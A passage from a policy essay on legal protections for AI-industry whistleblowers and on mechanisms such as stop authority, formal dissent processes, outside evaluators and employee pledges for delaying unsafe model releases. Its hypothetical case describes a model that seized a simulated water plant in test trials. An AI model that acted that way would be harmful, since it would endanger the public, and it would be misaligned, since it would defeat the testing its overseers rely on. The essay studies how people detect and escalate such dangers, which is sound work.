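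She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could, for example, keep her in her job until the case ends. California law requires judges to grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and to consider how the dismissal might deter other employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins her case, the court may make the company pay her lawyers' fees. The order covers only her employment, so the company can still release the model.

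The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A private lawsuit is a more serious threat because a senior researcher's lost pay and shares can be worth millions of dollars. But lawsuits take years, and some employees cannot afford to wait for the result.

The effect of the employee's report itself is less certain. If the company has violated SB 53, the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. If the danger involves no violation of the law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Attorney General may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or another agency. From January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish anonymised information each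 year about the reports received, which should show for the first time whether employees use the law.

### Contractors and everyone else

The bill's protections still extended to contractors when the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed it in July 2025. By September they covered only employees. Under the final text, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if their job includes responsibility for safety incidents.

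There is a reasonable case for this limit. People whose job is to assess risks can usually tell a dangerous result from a strange one, and a mistaken report can cost a company money and expose its secrets. Other employees can still report violations. The law also needed the approval of a governor who had vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. In September, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than that bill, with "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

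The argument from expertise justifies excluding someone in sales who has heard a rumour, but not contractors, whom laboratories often hire to do red-teaming and safety evaluations. A contractor may be the only person who has watched a model do something dangerous, and is also easier to drop than an employee, since the company can decline to renew the contract. Outside organisations that evaluate models for the laboratories get no protection from retaliation either. SB 53 could have protected contractors without inviting many more careless reports, because the requirement of reasonable cause already discourages them.

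Even among employees, it is unclear who is covered. Anyone who works on information security might count, since stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident. A narrower reading would include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely to be covered, but that a court may have to decide. An engineer might therefore learn whether they were protected only after losing their job.

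California's expert working group on frontier AI, whose June 2025 report SB 53 builds on, had suggested requiring only that whistleblowers report in good faith, an easier test to meet than the one in SB 53. The AI Whistleblower Initiative praised the group for this and for covering more than strict legal violations. But it thought the protections under discussion in California fell short of international standards, which already apply to most AI companies in other places where they operate.

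### Does one large model bring a company in?

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Institute for Law & AI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done this in January 2026, and only OpenAI was known to have enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer.

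A disclosure in December 2026 raised questions about Anthropic's position. Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. In a forum discussion of the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, inferred as an outsider that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more.

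If Nesov is right about even one model, Anthropic is covered, because the definition refers to a company that has trained "a frontier model". Nothing in the text ends that coverage if the company's later models are smaller. A company is also covered once it starts a training run that it intends to pass the threshold, even if it never releases the model. If Anthropic plans to use more than 10^26 operations for the model it has postponed until January 2027, it will be a frontier developer from the day the run begins, even if it wasn't one before.

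The calculation adds up all the training a model has received. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold even though neither stage does alone.

Once a company is covered, its smaller models are treated differently by different parts of the law:

| | Model above 10^26 operations | Smaller model from the same company |
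|---|---|---|
| Must the company follow its published framework for this model? | Yes, if it is a large developer | Not under SB 53 |
| Must it publish a report when it releases the model? | Yes | No |
| Can covered employees report a catastrophic danger from the model? | Yes | Yes |
| Can other employees report a skipped test as a violation of SB 53? | Yes, if the framework promised the test | Probably not |

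The difference arises because the duties in the first two rows concern "frontier models", whereas the whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model", a general-purpose model of any size. If most Claude models are below the threshold, an Anthropic safety evaluator could still report a catastrophic danger from one of them, as long as the company had trained at least one model above the threshold. But a product engineer who learned that the company had skipped a test on the same small model would probably have no violation to report.

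The more serious gap concerns companies that never cross the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, a new company could build a model as capable as today's best with, say, 5 × 10^25 operations, and its staff could rely only on California's general law. A safety engineer at a robot maker that has trained no such model is in the same position. The California Legislature foresaw part of this, noting that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. By 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. Kaplan's disclosure gives the Department a good reason to consider criteria other than computing power.

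### Other states and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also imposes safety duties on the largest developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act contains no whistleblower provisions. This omission matters less because New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors, and it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. An engineer who reports a danger likely to kill ten people could therefore be better protected in New York than in California, even though only California has a whistleblower law specific to AI.

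Illinois followed with SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Like California's SB 53, it requires an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents these as going beyond California's approach. SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. An auditor can discover a skipped test without any employee having to risk their job to report it.

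California may go further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set its own baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. If enacted, these proposals would help whistleblowers even without mentioning them, because each new duty on a company gives all its employees another violation they can safely report. State standards would also be harder for a company to weaken before a launch than a framework it writes itself.

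A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would prohibit retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with double the lost pay. SB 53, by contrast, may not protect warnings to Congress.

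The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed the bill, and cites restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for it. But by June 2026 the Senate had taken no action beyond the referral. As of early August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

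Congress could also weaken the existing protection. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). No such override is known to have become law. Opponents also dispute whether the executive branch can override these laws alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC, a privacy organisation, has contested every federal attempt to do so since December 2025.

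SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. An override would not necessarily affect California's general whistleblower law, which covers every industry. But if the override removed the duty to follow a safety framework, skipping a promised test would no longer be a violation, and most employees would have nothing left to report. Even if Congress explicitly spared whistleblower protections, the effect on whistleblowers would depend on which state duties the override removed.

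### The European Union

European law protects a wider range of whistleblowers. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 required member states to protect people who report certain breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work. It covers contractors, the self-employed, volunteers and former staff as well as employees, and extends some protection to relatives who could suffer retaliation. SB 53 does not cover relatives, which matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

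From 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a confidential online channel for such reports in November 2025, so people could report breaches for some months before the directive protected them.

The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, which SB 53 does not explicitly do, even when a danger is imminent. A person can generally go public if they have reported to an authority and it has failed to act in time, normally within three months. They can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authority would probably ignore or hide the report.

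The directive is also limited, because it protects only reports about breaches of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A badly shortened test could therefore be a breach, but a developer could argue that the remaining testing was adequate. Protection also depends on the national laws of the member states. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office about a model sold in Europe, but if the company then dismisses the engineer, a claim under, say, Irish employment law would be hard to bring.

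### One shortened test, three people

Suppose a San Francisco laboratory with more than $500 million in revenue has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. In its published framework, the laboratory promised to run 280 trials before release to test whether the model would attack a water plant on its own. Managers stop the testing after 40 trials, in two of which the model took control of the simulated plant. Ana, a safety evaluator, ran the trials. Ben, a product engineer, saw the results while preparing the launch. The laboratory hired Carla, a self-employed contractor, to red-team the model. Each considers telling a manager, the Attorney General or a journalist.

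The table shows how SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law would probably apply after the launch:

| | Manager | Attorney General | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, safety evaluator | Protected for reporting the broken promise or the danger | Protected for reporting the broken promise or the danger | No explicit protection |
| Ben, product engineer | Protected for reporting the broken promise, but probably not the danger alone | Protected for reporting the broken promise, but probably not the danger alone | No explicit protection |
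| Carla, contractor | Not protected, unless a court treats her as an employee | Not protected, unless a court treats her as an employee | No explicit protection |

Ana is in a good position because she can report either the broken promise or the danger. If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing", she could still report the danger, and the two successful attacks give her reasonable cause to take it seriously. Ben would then have nothing to report that the law clearly protects, though he could argue that preparing a launch made him partly responsible for managing the risk. With the framework as written, his safest course would be to report the broken promise and attach the evidence of danger, so that his report rests on a violation.

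Timing could also weaken Ben's legal position. The framework promises the trials *before release*, so until the launch the laboratory can say that it has broken no promise and might still run the other 240. An employee who speaks up the day before launch may therefore have less protection than one who waits until the day after, when the warning is much less useful. Ana does not have this problem, since a danger can exist before anyone has broken a rule. Ben could reduce his risk by pointing to something the company has already done, such as making a false statement about the tests.

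Carla has seen as much as Ana but has almost no protection. If she has worked full-time for the laboratory for years, she might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but she would have to risk her contract to find out. She could give her evidence to Ana, who would be protected if she reported it to the Attorney General, but the laboratory could still end Carla's contract for sharing it. If Carla worked in New York or an EU country, she could have a claim of her own.

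Going to a journalist is risky for all three. SB 53 would not protect any of them against dismissal or a lawsuit over confidential information, even if the story were true and persuaded the laboratory to finish the trials. In an EU country, the law might protect them if the attack on the water plant looked imminent, or if the authorities had received a report and done nothing.

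## What arrangements would let engineers delay an unsafe release?

Ana, the safety evaluator in the last example, could win her job back in court while the barely tested model stayed on sale. An objection can delay a release only if it has some effect before launch. Companies can make this possible by letting staff halt the work, requiring managers to answer formal dissent, or letting outsiders hold up a launch. Staff can also gain some power to delay a release by acting together.

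### Stopping the line

Stop authority is a recognised power to halt work until someone resolves a concern. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes it for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government, drawing on examples from other industries. Anyone on a Toyota production line who suspects a threat to quality or safety can pull a cord that stops the line while colleagues deal with it. Aviation trains junior crew members to speak up, because poor communication from junior to senior crew often causes accidents. Many construction and manufacturing firms let employees refuse hazardous work without fear of punishment.

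In her design, any technical employee could halt a training run through one designated colleague. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour, and each extension would need approval from someone more senior, up to the board. A junior engineer could therefore gain time for an investigation but could not stop the project alone.

OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, but this applies to training and tests, not launches. A laboratory could extend the idea by letting any evaluator delay a release for two days or until an executive answers the objection in a signed statement, whichever comes first. This would counter the pressure of a launch date, because managers could no longer release a system immediately by ignoring an objection. At Uber, the test cars kept driving for five days after Robbie Miller's warning. This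 rule would have kept them off the road until an executive answered him or two days passed.

The main drawback of a stop rule is false alarms. If delay costs $10 million a week, as in the earlier example, a two-day hold costs about $2.9 million and twenty holds cost about $57 million. Even if 19 of the 20 were false alarms, the rule would be worthwhile if the other hold prevented more than $57 million of harm. Hastings-Woodhouse also considered the risk that someone might use a false safety concern to sabotage the project. As an alternative, she suggested letting staff request a pause, which a compliance or risk team would have to review quickly. That reduces the risk of sabotage but lets the company refuse the pause. A company can also keep a stop rule but make it useless by never promoting anyone who has used it.

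American law offers little support to engineers who want to delay a release. Hastings-Woodhouse cites *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall*, a 1980 case which established that workers may refuse a task without penalty if they reasonably fear serious injury or death. But an evaluator usually fears harm to strangers rather than to themselves, and the right to refuse one's own task does not include a right to stop other people's work.

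### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, gives its staff two formal ways to dissent. A non-concurrence challenges a document that is still in draft, and a differing professional opinion challenges a position the agency has already adopted. A directive from the NRC (2023) explains how a differing professional opinion works:

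1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement informally with a supervisor or the managers responsible.
2. If that fails, the employee files a form describing the agency's position, the objection, its importance for safety and the likely consequences of ignoring it. The employee can also suggest members for a review panel.
3. A programme manager decides within 10 business days whether to accept the case, and may spend another 10 trying to settle it informally.
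4. The agency sets up a panel within 10 business days. It normally has three members, including one whom the employee suggested. None should have authority over the employee, and the agency tries to exclude anyone who helped to form the disputed position.
5. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates and reports within 75 business days. It is not supposed to consider the employee's qualifications or possible motives.
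6. A senior manager, normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document, decides within 30 business days and gives reasons. The panel's recommendations are not binding.
7. The employee has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's chief executive or, in some cases, its commissioners. The target for completing an appeal is 77 business days, and the result is final.

The target times before any appeal add up to 135 business days, or about six months. Employees cannot file anonymously, but one who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file the opinion and relay messages. Contractors can file but cannot appeal. Employees must still carry out work that follows from a decision they oppose.

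The process gives the dissenter a hearing from people who did not make the decision, then usually returns the matter to the office that made it. It has also been slow. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), written by a critic of the agency, describes a reactor in Arizona that lost one of its two emergency generators in an explosion. The owner asked to keep the reactor running without that generator for up to 62 days. The NRC approved the request, and members of its staff filed differing professional opinions against the approval. A panel working to the 2023 targets could have reported months after the 62 days ended.

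The NRC has since shortened its targets. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), it now aims to resolve a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15, down from 59. Staff assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish it. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days. But the change comes from a law and a presidential order meant to make licensing more efficient. The agency also now ranks each objection by its importance for safety before deciding how much effort to give it, and pressure to license faster could lead it to rank objections too low.

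### Did dissent at the NRC work?

Most of the evidence concerns whether staff trusted the process, not whether it made reactors safer. The NRC (2014) reported that staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions in about ten years. It surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said that management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey excluded former employees, some of whom may have left because of how the agency treated them. The NRC did not report how often a panel had sided with the dissenter.

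Earlier reviews were less favourable. A 2000 audit by the NRC's inspector general found that staff did not consider the process effective. Two years later, according to a transcript from the NRC (2002), a review panel told the commissioners that many people who had used the process found it valuable, but that others complained about delays, the quality of the panels and a lack of feedback. After reforms, the NRC said that two cases it had closed by the end of 2005 had led to improvements.

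Fear of punishment persisted, with 18% of staff in the 2014 figures worried that using the process could harm their careers and another 46% unsure. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported on a survey in which three-quarters of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after raising objections. The inspector general's office confirmed several such claims. A later internal study, in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that perceived reprisals might discourage dissent but did not conclusively show that reprisals were pervasive. The agency blacked out some survey results because so few people had filed dissents that readers might have identified them. A laboratory with a small evaluation team would have the same difficulty protecting dissenters' anonymity.

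For an AI release, the non-concurrence is the better model because it comes before the decision. Even 7.5 business days would be too long for an evaluator who has six, so filing an objection would have to suspend the launch until a panel replied. Three experts working full-time for ten business days would use 30 person-days, which is little compared with the cost of a delayed launch. The laboratory could defeat the process by choosing only panel members who want to launch, or by classifying every objection as minor.

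Written dissent can also help later inquiries. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the NRC's chairman for staff's non-concurrences, as part of an inquiry into whether the agency's rapid rule changes could weaken safety. Managers have more reason to answer an objection properly if they know that legislators may read it.

### Safety boards and reporting channels at laboratories

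Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of their 65 criteria was whether a framework encourages staff to speak up. Five companies did better than the rest:

| Company | Internal safety role | Commitment to staff who speak up | Score |
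|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant releases | Anonymous reports, no retaliation, a route to the board | 90% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Governance board of senior risk and legal staff | Anonymous reports, prompt handling | 90% |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Optional anonymity, protection from retaliation | 75% |
| xAI | Few details | Protection, including for some reports to government | 75% |
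| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations | Whistleblower policy, but no promise not to retaliate | 25% |

OpenAI did much better on formal oversight. Its Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory committee, though the company's leaders can make decisions without it. Its board oversight also scored 90%, because the board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and the board can reverse them. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, but Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic only 25% for board oversight because it had no dedicated risk committee. At most of the 12 companies, the chief executive kept broad discretion over whether to proceed.

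The scores measure only what companies have promised. OpenAI had the lowest speaking-up score of the five, yet it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns. Days later, it dismissed three safety researchers and said this had nothing to do with their speaking out. Since the assessment, OpenAI has specified when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, and California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns.

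Anonymous reporting protects an engineer from a manager who wants to launch, but Anthropic's channel was for reporting breaches of the company's own framework. A company can make such a channel less useful by promising less, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. An internal board can be weakened just as easily if its members' pay depends on launches, or if they receive the test results the night before a launch. A stronger board would slow releases somewhat and would sometimes stop a safe model, but it would pose little risk to secrets because its members already work for the company.

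### Who pays outside evaluators, and who sets their deadline?

Outside evaluators counter the pressure that a company's revenue and share price put on its own staff. They are less independent if the laboratory pays them, but a laboratory can also control evaluators it does not pay. METR and Redwood Research took no money for investigating the Hugging Face breach, yet their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards from the inquiry. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. In both cases the laboratory controlled access, and a laboratory that decides when access begins and when the model launches also sets the evaluators' deadline.

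None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined contained a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but these would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures had made its models safe.

A better arrangement would not let the laboratory choose its evaluator or set the timetable. All developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign an evaluator to each model, so the laboratory could not replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. The laboratory could not release the model until 20 business days after the evaluator had working access, in line with the EU's code of practice. If access came a week late, the launch would move by a week. The evaluator could also publish a short statement listing the planned tests it had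 completed and any objection to the release, without revealing trade secrets.

Laboratories could still undermine this arrangement by supplying an early version of the model, limiting how many queries the evaluator can run or narrowing the list of permitted tests. If delay costs $10 million a week, a wait of 20 business days would cost $40 million if none of it overlapped with the laboratory's own testing. Evaluators would also learn about unreleased models, so a careless employee or a hacker could expose several companies' secrets at once.

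Governments can delay a release without a laboratory's consent, and the US government did so in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Few public rules governed these interventions. Engineers can use this power better if the government publishes what it considers too dangerous and says who will receive the evidence.

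### A whistleblower office for the industry

Engineers also face pressure from the fear of losing their careers. In their study of 30 whistleblowers, Beri and Baker proposed a single office to receive and investigate reports about AI companies. People could report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform and receive a share of any penalty. The office would also advise people who were unsure whether they had reasonable grounds to think their company had broken a rule.

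Beri and Baker's main model is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. The programme pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty. Beri and Baker suggest a larger share for AI whistleblowers, unless penalties are high enough, because people at the leading laboratories have so much to lose. The reward must stay below the penalty, or a company and an employee could break the law together, collect the reward and split the profit.

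Penalties under current law are too small for this to work well. SB 53's largest penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be $300,000. An evaluator who stood to lose $2 million in pay and shares, as in the earlier example, would need a penalty of almost $6.7 million to break even. The office would also have nothing to share if the company had broken no rule, so vague safety frameworks would weaken the office as well as the laboratories' internal channels.

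According to Beri and Baker, false reports need not be a serious problem as long as the office rarely acts on them. If it often punished innocent companies, companies would gain less from obeying the rules. But sorting reports takes staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. With a team of 30 to 50, that is about 500 to 830 tips per employee. An AI office with a similar backlog could not respond in the six days before a launch, and its files would be an attractive target for anyone seeking laboratories' secrets.

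None of Beri and Baker's ten recommendations would let the office postpone a release. Rewards could encourage an employee to wait until a broken promise becomes a punishable violation, which may happen only on launch day. To help before then, the office would need a small team for urgent cases and the power to order a short delay, which a judge or expert panel would review within days.

### What employees have asked for together

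In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter, as reported by Robins-Early, in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks in open letter*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies should not use agreements or threats to employees' shares to prevent criticism about risks.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
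- Companies should support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest, because it tolerates some risk that real secrets will come out. Together, the principles would counter the pressure to stay silent, and an independent organisation that received a warning early enough could raise the alarm before launch. But none of them would require a company to delay a release. A company could also accept all four and still treat every disclosure as premature because its internal process had not finished.

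The statement *Pacing the Frontier* had far more support. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei and other founders of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A later version of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

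OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, Axios reported. This support made signing safer and gave the request more weight in Washington, but it also made the number of signatures weak evidence of how many employees would oppose their own company's launch. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Such an agreement would reduce the pressure from rivals, but each laboratory could secretly ignore it unless someone checked compliance.

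### Why it is harder to replace a group

The replaceability argument, that a colleague will sign anyway, depends on the colleague's decision being fixed, but engineers who act together can change what their colleagues decide.

An evaluator who refuses to approve a release is more likely to delay it if all the evaluators have agreed not to sign while a colleague's documented objection remains unanswered. Suppose any one of ten evaluators can approve a release, and one refuses. If each of the other nine has an independent 50% chance of refusing too, the chance that nobody signs is about 0.2%. If all ten have made the agreement and each has a 95% chance of keeping to it, the chance that nobody signs rises to 63%.

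The evaluators also have to know one another's intentions. Someone who would refuse with eight colleagues may sign off on the release if she expects to be alone. They could solve this with a pledge to refuse that takes effect only when eight of the ten have joined. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, made a related point when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that it helped to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

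Managers could get around a pledge by splitting up the team or hiring outside testers, who would rarely have a professional licence to lose. But finding and briefing replacements takes time, which helps the engineers when the launch is six days away. The pledge should let members refuse only over false statements and unanswered objections, because a group free to refuse for any reason might block a safe release over an unrelated grievance. Members should also share only the test data they need to judge an objection, since each extra person who sees the data makes a leak more likely.

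A union could turn such a pledge into a contract with the employer. The contract could require a good reason for every dismissal, guarantee a minimum period for planned tests and let staff refuse to sign reports they believe to be false. The company would need the union's agreement to change these terms just before a launch, whereas it can change its own policy alone. There is a partial precedent at the NRC, where a representative of the staff union belonged to the group that studied reprisals against dissenters.

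Union organising at AI laboratories has so far had aims other than delaying unsafe releases. In 2025 some Google DeepMind staff in London sought to unionise, mainly over military uses of the company's AI. A union representing a whole laboratory might be reluctant to oppose a launch, because many of its members would own shares that could rise in value if the launch went well. Evaluators might therefore do better negotiating separately, but a strike by a small group would put less pressure on the company, which could move their work to contractors.
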